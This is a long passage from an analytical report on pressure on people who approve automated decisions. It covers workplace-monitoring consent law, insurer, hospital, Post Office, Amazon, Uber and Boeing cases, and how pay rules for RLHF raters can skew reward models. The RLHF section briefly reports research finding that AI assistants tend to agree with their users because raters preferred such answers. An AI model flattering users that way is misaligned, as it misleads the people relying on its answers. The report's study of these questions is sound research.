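The last column is the hardest to fill in, partly because people disagree about what counts as a harm. The EDPB allows some incentives. In one of its examples, a shopper who withdraws consent loses personalised discounts but still gets the general ones, and the board sees no harm in that. Suppose the insurer paid nurses an extra $20 a month for letting it record their screens. A nurse who declined would keep her normal pay, as the shopper keeps the general discounts. But the Working Party's requirement that neither answer should have any consequences looks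 stricter, and $20 matters more to a nurse who is behind on her rent. An employer could also turn the bonus into a penalty over time by holding down everybody's basic pay.

Having to ask for an alternative can also make it harder to refuse. Meta employees who wanted an exemption had to identify themselves at a company that had just announced thousands of layoffs. If Meta brings the programme back as an option, hiding refusals from everyone involved in appraisals or layoffs will make employees freer to refuse.

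### What regulators use in place of consent

An employer that cannot rely on consent has to justify the monitoring itself, usually by showing that it serves a legitimate purpose, that it is necessary for that purpose, that nothing less intrusive would work, and that the intrusion is proportionate to the benefit.

Serco failed because it had not shown that it needed facial recognition to record attendance. The regulator thought ID cards or fobs would do, and according to DLA Piper it saw little evidence that Serco had considered disciplining the people who misused them. In its 2017 opinion, the Working Party similarly called keystroke and mouse logging a disproportionate way to deal with the security risks of working from home. It also considered a transport company that put cameras in its drivers' cabs to improve their driving, and thought that phone-blocking equipment or automatic emergency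 braking might prevent accidents with less intrusion.

Freely given consent would not have made that company's monitoring lawful. The EDPB holds that even valid consent does not justify collecting data that is unnecessary for the stated purpose. The EU's AI Act goes further by banning employers from using AI to infer their employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and workers cannot waive the ban. California's Assembly Bill 1883 also addresses this practice.

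The insurer could probably justify some monitoring on these grounds. It needs the nurses' answers to seeded errors to learn how many wrong denials they approve, but it does not need a camera on each desk. A catch rate for the whole team may be enough. The Working Party also wanted employers to use data only for the purpose for which they collected it. In its example, a company may log who enters a server room for security reasons, but may not continuously track people's comings and goings if it also uses the records to judge their performance. By the same reasoning, an insurer that collected override rates to test its AI system should not pass them to the manager who conducts appraisals. Withholding them would protect the nurses' privacy and make it safer for them to refuse.

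### Less say for the worker

The obvious criticism is that this approach protects workers by no longer asking for their consent. The employer weighs its own interests against theirs, and a regulator may check the result years later, as with Serco. Workers can still object, which is no easier than refusing consent. Under the GDPR, an employer that relies on its legitimate interests must then stop the monitoring unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

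The PwC case shows how little workers may gain when their employer is fined. Lexgo's *When employee consent is the start of the problem, not the end* calls the breach "purely technical", because the company was entitled to use the same data for the same purpose on another legal ground. Staff were owed a truthful explanation, which has some value, but the fine gave them no more power over their data.

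The reply is that workers had no real say to lose. A necessity test also protects people who would never dare to refuse, which matters when only one person in more than 2,000 complains. This argument seems right for data an employer plainly needs, but it is less convincing for something like Meta's programme, where a worker might reasonably want to decide for herself whether to help train her replacement.

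Even a free individual choice would give her little control over that. If all 1,800 people who signed the petition had been able to opt out, Meta could still have trained its agents on their colleagues. Li Andersson, who chairs the European Parliament's employment committee, told Carolan that privacy is "woefully insufficient" as a basis for digital law in the workplace, because Meta is less interested in how individuals behave than in pooling their labour.

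Workers can bargain over monitoring as a group. Article 88 of the GDPR lets countries set more specific rules on employees' personal data, by law or by collective agreement. In Germany, a works council elected by employees must agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the council and the employer cannot agree, an arbitration board decides. Employers cannot ordinarily dismiss council members, so members who refuse on the staff's behalf risk much less than an Amazon driver who refused alone.

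A collective agreement can still fail individual workers, since a council might accept cameras in one department in return for better pay in all of them. The EU's Court of Justice limited this in December 2024, when it held that such agreements must meet the GDPR's ordinary requirements, including necessity, and that courts may review them fully. The larger problem is that many workers have no collective agreement. Only about 6% of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, and Meta's staff had a petition, but the company was free to ignore it.

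### From consent to approvals

The test of a costless alternative applies to reviewers with little change. The nurse who approved the stroke patient's denial had an alternative visible on her screen, but it was far from costless. The burden of proof should also carry over, because the insurer sets the quota and runs the appraisals. It is better placed to show that refusing is safe than a nurse is to show that it isn't.

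Passing the test shows less about an approval than about consent. A worker who agrees to appear in a film without thinking about it has still given valid consent, because the face is her own. But a nurse who approves a file without thinking about it has not checked it, and the patient bears the result. For the same reason, an employer should not demand reasons from someone who declines to be filmed, while it can fairly ask a nurse why she overrode a recommendation, since the patient's care depends on the answer.

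A worker's power to waive her own rights does not extend to other people's. If the nurse signs the form and the insurer records her screen, the recording will show the stroke patient's file, including his falls, his address and the stairs he has to climb. Her signature covers her own keystrokes but not his medical history, and it could not cover her decision, made on the same screen, to deny him two weeks of rehabilitation.

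## Cases in which staff were pressed to agree with a system

The claims nurse is invented, but former staff of naviHealth, an American company that manages nursing-home care for health insurers, have described a job much like hers. In several other cases, people have said that an organisation they depended on pressed them to go along with a computer system. Four questions help to compare these cases: could the reviewer see the error, could she refuse, what did she lose by refusing, and what did the organisation later use her approval to prove? Some of the answers come from court judgments. Others come from journalists or undecided lawsuits and should be read with more caution.

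### Staying within 1% of a prediction

UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, bought naviHealth in 2020. naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient leaving hospital with six million earlier patients and predicts how many days he will need in a nursing home. A case manager, typically a nurse or therapist, collects the patient's records, runs the algorithm, and either asks for more days or recommends that the insurer stop paying. One of the company's doctors makes the final decision.

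Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents showing that in 2022 each case manager had to keep their patients' combined days of stay within 3% of the total the algorithm had predicted. In 2023 the target was 1%, so if the algorithm had predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, those patients could stay no more than 101 days between them.

Case managers could often see when a prediction was wrong, because they talked to patients and read their records. In 2021, several complained internally that the company had cut off payment for very sick patients, including two who still needed antibiotics through a drip. But the case managers were short of time. One had 27 patients, and as many as 40 in one week, and said it was impossible to take in all the information.

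Case managers could ask for more days, but the former case managers STAT interviewed said the company denied most of these requests. Asking was also risky because, according to former staff, missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing her performance goals, including the one for length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so her dismissal does not show that naviHealth would have fired her for long stays alone.

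A 1% target is very strict when applied to one case manager's patients. Suppose the algorithm predicts 17 days for everyone and is right on average, but the time patients need has a standard deviation of eight days (an invented figure). A case manager with 27 patients at a time would discharge about 48 a month. Even if each patient stayed exactly as long as necessary, chance would put her over the target in about 44% of months.

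A single patient could also use up a case manager's whole allowance. An association of nursing homes told the Senate about a patient for whom the algorithm had predicted 13.2 days, but who needed a drip for another 16. To give this patient the extra 16 days and stay within 1%, a case manager would need more than 90 other patients with 17-day predictions to leave exactly on time. The 2023 target also counted patients who soon went back to hospital, so a patient whose health collapsed might have improved the case manager's figures.

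UnitedHealth denies that it uses the algorithm to refuse care or rewards staff for doing so. It told STAT that doctors make every adverse decision under Medicare's rules, and that it judges staff on many factors. A spokesperson for naviHealth said the 1% target was based on company-wide data, and that missing it would only lead supervisors to look into why. Chance matters little across thousands of patients, so the target makes more sense for the whole company than for one case manager. But the documents also listed it among a case manager's own goals for the year.

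This defence depends on the doctors, while STAT's evidence about targets and discipline concerns case managers. When staff complained that one doctor kept rejecting their recommendations, a supervisor told them the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that the company had not known about the complaint and that it trains its doctors to read every document in a case.

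Even when an independent contractor overturns a denial on appeal, the patient might be protected only briefly. A former case manager said her supervisor told her to request new records as soon as a patient won, so that the company could start another review, and that it nearly always issued a second denial. The company replied that a patient's circumstances may have changed, for instance because someone has installed a ramp at home, and that it sometimes simply disagrees with the contractor.

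Patients and their families sued in November 2023. A judge threw out several of their claims but let them argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, under which "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The doctors' approvals are now important evidence of whether they did. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over evaluation, pay and discipline records, going back to November 2017, for the case managers and doctors who made recommendations about this care. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and the algorithm in 2019. The increase fits the former employees' accounts, but it could have other causes.

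The judge deferred the question of whether the algorithm decides coverage. The case was still open in August 2026, when the patients' lawyers asked the court not to let UnitedHealth add a defence more than a year after the deadline (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). No court has yet found that naviHealth pressed anyone to agree with its algorithm.

### Two nurses and two sepsis alerts

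Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, told the Wall Street Journal in June 2023 about an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Nurses vs. AI* in Becker's Hospital Review, she was sure the alert was wrong because the system had not accounted for her patient's leukaemia. Hospital rules required nurses to follow a set protocol after such an alert unless a doctor approved an override, and she told the Journal that she could face discipline if she turned out to be wrong. She took the patient's blood, as the protocol required, and he did not have sepsis.

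The hospital's rule may still have been sensible. Suppose missing a case of sepsis does 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary blood test. Staff should then test anyone whose chance of having sepsis is above about 2%, so a nurse would have to be more than 98% sure that a patient didn't have it before she skipped the test. Having a doctor confirm her judgement is a reasonable way to protect the patient, but also threatening her with discipline gives her a reason not to ask the doctor.

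The University of California, which runs the hospital, has published a more favourable account of AI and sepsis, though not as a reply to Beebe. A member of its staff says every emergency patient once went through a demanding sepsis protocol, and credits an AI model with sparing those not at serious risk from it.

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Nevada, had a stronger reason to refuse, because the treatment itself was dangerous. He was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with very low blood pressure and the computer flagged her for sepsis. The nurse in charge told him to start her on a fluid drip. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, which meant that her kidneys were failing and the fluid could end up in her lungs. The nurse in charge told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, and he refused.

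A doctor overheard the argument and stepped in. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that the doctor ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid, while the South Florida Times reports that the woman received a slow infusion of fluids. In both accounts, Hart's refusal stood and the woman did not get the treatment that the alert had prompted. The hospital said it could not comment on a particular case, but that it uses AI to support its staff's judgement, not to replace it.

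Hart was as dependent on his employer as Beebe was on hers, and neither published account mentions any punishment. It helped that Hart could see the catheter without relying on the computer, and that a doctor with more authority than the nurse in charge happened to be within earshot. If the doctor had been in another room, Hart would have had to keep refusing on his own or give in. The story comes mainly from Hart, who told it some years after it happened.

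Beebe later had more influence as a representative of her union, whose contract entitled it to a formal discussion before the hospital introduced new devices. She used that right when the hospital wanted to put BioButtons, small sensors that track vital signs, on patients in her unit. The hospital tried the sensors for about a year alongside its existing monitoring, then dropped them because their alerts offered no clear advantage. Beebe says nurses were spotting the sickest patients faster than the device. Her objections may not have affected the decision, but the trial let the hospital compare the device with staff who were still using their own judgment.

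### "Accept now"

The best-documented case involves ordinary accounting software. Subpostmasters run local branches of the UK's Post Office, usually inside their own shops. They are contractors, and many have put their savings into the business. Alan Bates paid £175,000 for a shop in North Wales with a flat above it and a Post Office branch inside. In 2000, the Post Office made him and other subpostmasters start using a computer system called Horizon for their accounts.

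Horizon sometimes reported a shortfall, meaning that a branch had less money than it should have. More than 500 people, most of them subpostmasters, eventually sued the Post Office, saying it had blamed them for shortfalls caused by errors in Horizon. The first main judgment, Mr Justice Fraser's *Judgment (No.3) "Common Issues"* (2019), dealt with their contracts.

At the end of each accounting period, at first a week and later four or five weeks, a subpostmaster had to declare the branch's accounts complete before the branch could move into the next period on Horizon. She could not dispute a shortfall on the screen, so she had to press "accept now" and telephone a helpline. She could put off paying by choosing to "settle centrally", but Fraser found that the Post Office still treated the money as a debt. He pointed out that a statement including £3,000 of disputed items looked the same as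 one the subpostmaster agreed with.

Subpostmasters usually could not find Horizon's errors either. Bates was better placed than most because he had worked with electronic tills before. When Horizon showed an unexplained difference of more than £6,000 in December 2000, he traced about £5,000 of it to payments the system had counted twice. Neither he nor the Post Office staff who visited him could explain the remaining £1,000 or so. Subpostmasters had been able to look into shortfalls themselves under the old paper system, but with Horizon, the Post Office controlled the data they needed.

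A subpostmaster who refused to pay could lose the branch. The Post Office chased Bates for the money throughout 2001 and eventually wrote it off, so in a narrow sense his refusal succeeded. In November 2003, while he was still challenging Horizon's accuracy, it ended his contract. Bates believes it did so because of that challenge, but the judgment did not decide whether the Post Office had broken its contracts. Other subpostmasters paid shortfalls themselves, went bankrupt or went to prison. Their treatment is an extreme example of Elish's moral crumple zone, in which the person nearest to a system takes the blame for its failures.

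The Post Office then used the declarations as evidence against the people who had made them. It argued that subpostmasters were its agents, and that an agent is legally bound by the accounts he submits unless he can prove a mistake in them. Fraser rejected this for any period in which the subpostmaster had contacted the helpline about a disputed item. He held that the statement for such a period was not an agreed account, because the subpostmaster had no option but to "accept" it. He added that making subpostmasters prove the mistake would require "the impossible", since Horizon did not give them the information to do so.

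An earlier judge had reached the opposite result in 2007, after the Post Office sued Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire, for about £25,800. Castleton had signed his accounts but said that the losses were errors in Horizon, and he had rung the helpdesk about them several times. He represented himself in court. The judge reasoned that because Castleton accepted his own entries and the arithmetic, it was "inescapable" that Horizon had been working properly. Fraser declined to follow that decision, partly because nobody seemed to have told the earlier judge that Horizon had no way of disputing an item, which made the signed accounts weaker evidence that Castleton agreed with the figures.

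Fraser's ruling on the statements helped people who had telephoned, and it did not require any particular wording. One subpostmistress had called the helpline many times before somebody asked whether she wanted to report "a dispute", which she thought she had been doing all along. But a subpostmaster who was too frightened or discouraged to call would have left a record that still looked like agreement.

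In its defence, the Post Office said that some subpostmasters had knowingly submitted false accounts, and that it could not control a network of more than 11,000 branches if the claimants were right. This was a real difficulty, because the Post Office left cash and stock with people it could not supervise from day to day. After the judgment, Computer Weekly reported its chairman as saying that it had taken the criticisms on board but would keep defending the case. It tried to appeal on 26 grounds and lost on all of them, according to a later Computer Weekly article. In its *Summary of the Common Issues Judgment*, written for internal use, the Post Office accepted that the ruling favoured the subpostmasters in almost all areas.

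In his final judgment, in December 2019, Fraser found numerous faults in Horizon itself (LexisNexis, *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, 2020). In 2024, Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions that had relied on the system.

### Managers who could overrule the computer

A manager may also have to approve a system's decision about somebody else's job. In 2019, The Verge published a letter from a lawyer for Amazon to the US agency that hears complaints about workers' rights. A former worker at a Baltimore warehouse had complained of being fired for legally protected activity. The lawyer replied that Amazon fired the worker for low productivity, and that its system tracked each worker's rate and automatically generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". Amazon told The Verge that supervisors could override the system. It later denied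 dismissing anyone automatically and said it offered struggling workers support and coaching before dismissing them.

These statements are compatible, since a supervisor can have the power to stop a dismissal that a system generates. Showing that no supervisor had been involved helped Amazon answer the charge of retaliation, because software has no personal motive to punish a particular worker. Amazon also faced the charge that machines were firing people, and there it helped to show that a supervisor could have stepped in.

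The Amazon warehouse dismissed about 300 full-time workers over productivity in a 13-month period when it employed roughly 2,500 people. Amazon did not say how many dismissals supervisors had stopped, or whether stopping one counted against them. A supervisor might well know that a worker was slow because a conveyor belt had broken down, but whether she would say so could depend on how her own manager judged her team's output. California's new Senate Bill 947 tries to address this problem by requiring a person to corroborate such decisions.

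Uber closed the accounts of several drivers after its software flagged them for possible fraud. The drivers argued in court that Uber had dismissed them by algorithm, which the GDPR restricts. Uber said that a specialist team had investigated each case and that two of its members had to agree before it closed an account permanently. A Dutch court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that the human involvement had been little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had, and they had decided from an office in Kraków without hearing from the drivers.

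Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes", including meaningful human review. It also said the case concerned only a few drivers whose accounts it had closed between 2018 and 2020.

This is a court's finding about the quality of a review, so it is stronger evidence than anything published about Amazon's supervisors. But the drivers did not need to show why the review was poor, and the ruling does not establish that anyone pressed the team in Kraków to agree. The reviewers may have feared a manager, or they may have had too little information. In either case, requiring two of them to agree would not have helped if both saw the same fraud alert and neither spoke to the driver.

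### Engineers who sign for the regulator

Organisations also put pressure on reviewers where no AI is involved. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, does not have enough staff to check every detail of every aircraft, so it authorises some of Boeing's employees to make certain checks and approvals on its behalf, though Boeing still pays them.

These employees generally have the skill to find a fault, so their main difficulty is that they depend on their employer for their jobs. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. A House of Representatives committee published the figures during its investigation of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. The survey measured employees' perceptions and did not establish that pressure had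 led any of them to approve something unsafe.

In December 2020, Congress made it unlawful for supervisors at makers of large passenger aircraft to interfere with employees' work for the regulator. Interference includes harassment, threats, and giving employees other duties that conflict with that work. A similar law for health insurers could therefore cover a quota of 80 files a day as well as a manager's threat to take away a shift.

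Engineers in the unit still depended on Boeing's managers after the law passed. In February 2024, an expert panel requested by Congress reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit and reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But it found that managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide who is laid off first. An engineer who knows this may feel pressed to agree even if nobody threatens her.

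In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for a series of safety violations. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed one of the authorised staff to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could deliver it on time, although that person had decided it did not meet the standards. The FAA did not say in its announcement whether the person gave in. Boeing said it was reviewing the proposal, and pointed to a safety and quality plan it had adopted the year before under the FAA's supervision.

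The whole proposed fine equaled about 25 minutes of Boeing's 2024 revenue, so it was unlikely to outweigh the value of delivering aircraft on time. A supervisor might worry more about a personal penalty, which the 2020 law also allows. The regulator's public support may be the most useful part of the case for the person asked to sign.

### How common the pressure is

A single good case report can establish that a kind of pressure exists. The naviHealth documents show that a company set its staff a target for agreeing with an algorithm, and the Bates judgment shows that an organisation recorded people as agreeing when they had no way to disagree. To learn how often such pressure occurs, one would also need to know about reviewers who were not pressured, and they seldom contact journalists.

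STAT based its account of the 1% target on internal documents and interviews with three former employees. UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of current and former employees had been involved in decisions to end coverage. The three STAT interviewed may have been unusually unhappy or unusually willing to talk. Several former staff also told STAT they found the algorithm useful and objected only to how managers applied it.

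Known cases can also make the problem look rarer than it is. When a reviewer quietly approves a bad output, the log entry looks normal and her manager has no reason to mention it. Bates became known because he kept writing letters for years and organised other subpostmasters. According to the claimants, the Post Office had told many of them that they were the only ones having trouble with Horizon, which would have made each of them less likely to complain.

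Successful refusals may be the hardest to find. If a nurse questions an alert and a colleague agrees with her, the patient gets the right treatment and no one reports the incident. Hart's case was memorable because the nurse in charge argued with him.

Surveys come closer to measuring how common the pressure is. National Nurses United, an American union, asked 1,042 nurses in 2023 whether an algorithm had ever prompted them to make choices they believed were not in their patients' interests. About 24% said yes. Of those, 17% said they were allowed to override it, 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31%, or about 7% of all respondents, said they could not override it at all. The union was campaigning against such systems at the time, and nurses with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could well be lower.

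Like the Boeing survey, it relied on what people said about their own situation. The records that UnitedHealth must hand over could show more, because they cover how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined its case managers. A researcher who also knew what each case manager had recommended could check whether those who often asked for more days were disciplined more often than colleagues with similar patients who rarely asked. But much of the material may stay confidential, and a settlement could end the case before anyone makes the comparison.

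## Paid raters whose judgements train AI models

Companies pay raters to judge AI outputs and use the judgements to train or test a model. Raters affect how the model answers everyone who uses it later, while a case manager who gives way to an algorithm's prediction affects one patient's care. Many raters need the money and can lose the work without warning. If that changes which answers they choose, the developer trains the model on what raters thought they were supposed to like.

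### From a choice to a training signal

A rater typically sees a question with two answers from an AI model and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to fit a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score. If *g* is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*g*)).

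Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The developer adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible, then trains the original model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for straying too far from how it answered before. The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

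The reward model also scores answers that no rater has seen, so if raters keep choosing long answers to medical questions, it may learn to reward length on other topics too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the method treats disagreement between raters as random noise around a stable preference. It does not account for a rater who picks an answer because she is afraid of losing work.

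### What raters report about their work

The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025, and interviewed 15 of them. Some rated search results or chatbot answers, while others moderated content or wrote examples. The resulting report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, gives a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for this time.

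Employers gave 69% of respondents an estimated time for each task, and more than half of this group said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A worker at Telus, one of the contractors, described having five minutes to review a video that might last three hours, with no pay for extra time. 86% of respondents said their employer's criteria for staying in good standing were somewhat or very unclear. Almost a third had been suspended, and 88% of those were not paid during the suspension. One suspended worker had no formal way to appeal and was out of work for three months, until a manager stepped in.

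Better-paid work can disappear just as quickly. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", describes a writer called Katya (a pseudonym) who had lost her previous work to AI. Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with training data, paused her project two days after she started, then cancelled it. A few days later it offered her another. She accepted, and the induction call was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed. She worked until she had to sleep.

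*Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) reports 639 complete survey responses, collected in 2024 from people on two online platforms that pay for small tasks. Respondents earned an average of $1.22 an hour, slightly more than the national average of $1.01, but spent only about 12 hours a week on the platforms. Three in four depended on this income to pay their bills. In a focus group, one worker recalled that people who complained together about a pay cut were banned. The tasks ranged from labelling images to liking videos, so many of these people were not raters in the narrow sense.

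AWU-CWA and TechEquity publish no replies from the employers. Scale AI employed some of their respondents, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a paper presenting a public set of human ratings, describes the company more favourably. According to the paper, Scale AI sets pay by skill and local living costs, has specialists who review pay disputes, and runs an anonymous hotline for contractors' concerns. Both accounts may be accurate, since a company can run a hotline and still leave suspended raters without an explanation.

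None of these samples is random. The American survey circulated on social media and through workers' networks. In the invitation, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, TechEquity and AWU-CWA said one aim was to support organisations "working to build worker power", so people with grievances had more reason to respond. The Egyptian researchers recruited through tasks on the platforms, which avoids that problem but misses anyone the platforms had banned. Of the 81 people surveyed for *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), 83% were unemployed when surveyed, perhaps because former workers are freer to talk. For *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), Wilson, Mair and colleagues reached 134 Kenyan workers through a workers' collective, and only 33 of them said they checked user preferences.

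The surveys are therefore good evidence that such conditions exist at several large contractors, but weak evidence of how common they are among raters. Neither the American nor the Egyptian survey reports how often people chose an answer they thought was worse.

### How pay rules can bend a judgement

Employers have good reasons to check raters' work. They cannot see how carefully a rater compared two answers, and a rater paid by the task earns more by clicking at random. Many comparisons also have no agreed right answer, so a strange choice may be careless or sincere.

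One remedy is to hide questions with known answers among the real ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tested this with 90 people on an online platform. Those who got every hidden question right were also more accurate on the other questions than those who missed at least one. The difference was larger when the hidden questions looked like ordinary ones than when they contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Hidden questions therefore help identify careless raters, which also protects careful raters from competing with people who don't read the answers.

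The value of such a test depends heavily on who decides the right answers. Liu and colleagues recommend questions on which almost any careful person would agree, and suggest finding them by selecting the pairs on which an existing reward model is most certain. On most of the datasets they examined, the model matched the human choice for more than 90% of such pairs. They add that experts could check the selection. Without that check, a rater who correctly disagrees with the model when it is confident but wrong would fail the test and could lose her bonus.

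Employers may also compare raters with one another. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), low agreement with other raters was one possible ground for exclusion. The team excluded one person, and restoring that person's 14 reviews changed the main result only from 72.4% to 72.3%. However, this comparison cannot show whether the exclusion rule affected how the 46 remaining raters judged.

Paying for agreement gives raters a reason to predict what others will choose, much as Prendergast's yes men predict what the manager thinks. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A and everyone expects A to be popular. If half of the others switch to A to secure their bonus, A wins 85% of the ratings and the reward gap doubles from 0.85 to 1.73, although nobody has changed their mind. The minority may also have been right. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data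 labelling, notes that people are more likely to recognise hate speech aimed at their own racial group, and that a majority vote can override their judgement. It also reports that the threat of non-payment makes workers in poorer countries suppress their own views and guess "what the requester wants". When the criteria are unclear, raters have little to rely on except such guesses.

Speed targets leave less time for rereading. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), rereading was significantly more common among raters who agreed with each other, though agreement does not prove they were right. Hurried raters may also make the same mistakes as each other. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), common errors in preference data include mistaking length for helpfulness and preferring wrong answers when they are fluent. A rater with five minutes is probably more likely to make both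 errors.

Some raters save time by asking an AI model for answers. Andrew Lauzon, who worked on Google's models for the contractor GlobalLogic, said raters who didn't know something were told to ask Gemini, Google's own model, instead of researching it themselves. A rater who does this relies on the system much as the claims nurse does when judging a recommendation by its summary.

### One comparison rated in three ways

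Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. Answer A briefly warns her that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and tells her to ask a pharmacist. Answer B is four times as long and doesn't give the warning until the sixth paragraph. When raters judge for themselves, they prefer A 70% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85.

Now suppose 40% of the ratings become random because the raters are tired or careless. A wins 70% of the remaining ratings and half of the random ones, or 62% overall, and the gap shrinks to 0.49. If the raters instead give that 40% to B because they think the people checking their work expect the longer answer, A wins only 42%. The gap is then −0.32, so the reward model scores the worse answer higher.

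The effect on the chatbot also depends on how strongly the developer penalises departures from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe, training multiplies the odds of A over B by *e*^(*g*/*λ*), where *λ* is the strength of the penalty. The last column of the table is for *λ* = 0.2 and a chatbot that originally gave the two answers equally often.

| What happens to 40% of the ratings | Ratings won by A | Reward gap | How often the trained chatbot gives A rather than B |
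|---|---|---|---|
| Raters judge for themselves, as in the other 60% | 70% | 0.85 | 99% |
| Raters flip a coin | 62% | 0.49 | 92% |
| Raters choose B because they think it is expected | 42% | −0.32 | 17% |

The coin flips do limited damage, but the shared pressure makes the chatbot usually give the worse answer. The preference would reverse even if only 29% of the ratings went to B because of that pressure.

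With the coin flips, B might win a small batch by luck, but A will almost certainly come out ahead over thousands of ratings. The gap will stay near 0.49. With shared pressure, more data makes the wrong result more certain. A would win a majority of 100 ratings about 4% of the time, but practically never a majority of 1,000.

Hiring more people from the same contractor may also help less than it seems. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200 would provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters if the correlation within each group were 0.1. They chose 0.1 as an illustration because nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

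Quality checks would catch the coin flips more easily than the shared pressure. Raters who flip a coin 40% of the time get about 20% of easy hidden questions wrong. Raters who choose what they think is expected may get them all right, because the expected answer to an easy question is usually correct. Heavy pressure could make the ratings look more reliable. If 80% of the ratings on this pair went to B because raters thought it was expected, two raters would agree 76% of the time, compared with 58% if everyone judged for themselves.

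### Whether this has happened in a real model

No published study seems to have measured how much pay rules or the fear of losing work have changed a deployed model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus mainly on distress among raters. They propose ways to look for a similar effect and acknowledge that its size in real systems is unknown. They note that most evidence of distress comes from content moderators, not from people who compare answers.

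The ratings offer some indirect evidence. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that raters' inconsistencies in two RLHF datasets leaned in particular directions, so they did not fully cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. But people can also be inconsistent because they have no settled opinion, so the result does not show that pay is the cause.

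Raters have probably passed another shared bias on to deployed models, without anyone needing to threaten them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that several AI assistants tended to agree with their users and that human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views.

A direct test would be much easier to arrange than a trial in an insurance company. Researchers could randomly assign raters to be paid either a flat rate or for matching the majority, train a small model on each group's ratings, and have people with no stake in either model compare the two.

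### How much of the rating AI now does

AI models have taken over part of the raters' work. In 2022, Anthropic described a method in which a model compares answers against written principles. The company used this method to make its assistant less harmful, but still relied on people's choices to make the assistant helpful. Munir and colleagues describe a broader shift in data labelling, in which people check a model's labels instead of writing their own, and in some cases models work alone. People who check labels are prone to confirm any plausible suggestion, as in the experiments on automation bias.

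Developers can often test automatically whether code works. 凤凰网 reports that AI companies have paid billions of dollars for professionals to write detailed criteria for good work on tasks that have no such test. Katya's cancelled project was this kind of work, and each task took several hours.

People still do much of the work. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes laid-off professionals and underemployed writers among those training the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate, though not all involve rating. The leading developers do not seem to publish what share of their feedback comes from people, so outsiders cannot tell how far AI has replaced human raters.

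An AI judge doesn't depend on a wage, but it may have learned its preferences from raters who did. Written criteria can also spread the effects of pressure further than a single rating would. If an expert adds a criterion because she thinks the client expects it, and the developer uses her list to score 10,000 answers, her guess affects every score.

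## Legal tests of meaningful human review

Laws on human review seldom apply to raters, because they cover decisions about particular people, such as whether to hire an applicant or pay for a patient's care. They do apply to many people in jobs like the claims nurse's, so lawmakers have had to specify what such a person must do before her approval counts.

Some laws require a company to have somebody oversee the system, or reconsider a decision if the affected person asks. Other laws exempt a company from the rules on automated decisions if its staff really make the decisions. That exemption gives the company a reason to exaggerate what its reviewers do, so a lot depends on how closely their work is examined under the law.

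### Token involvement under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent, though employers can seldom rely on their employees' consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

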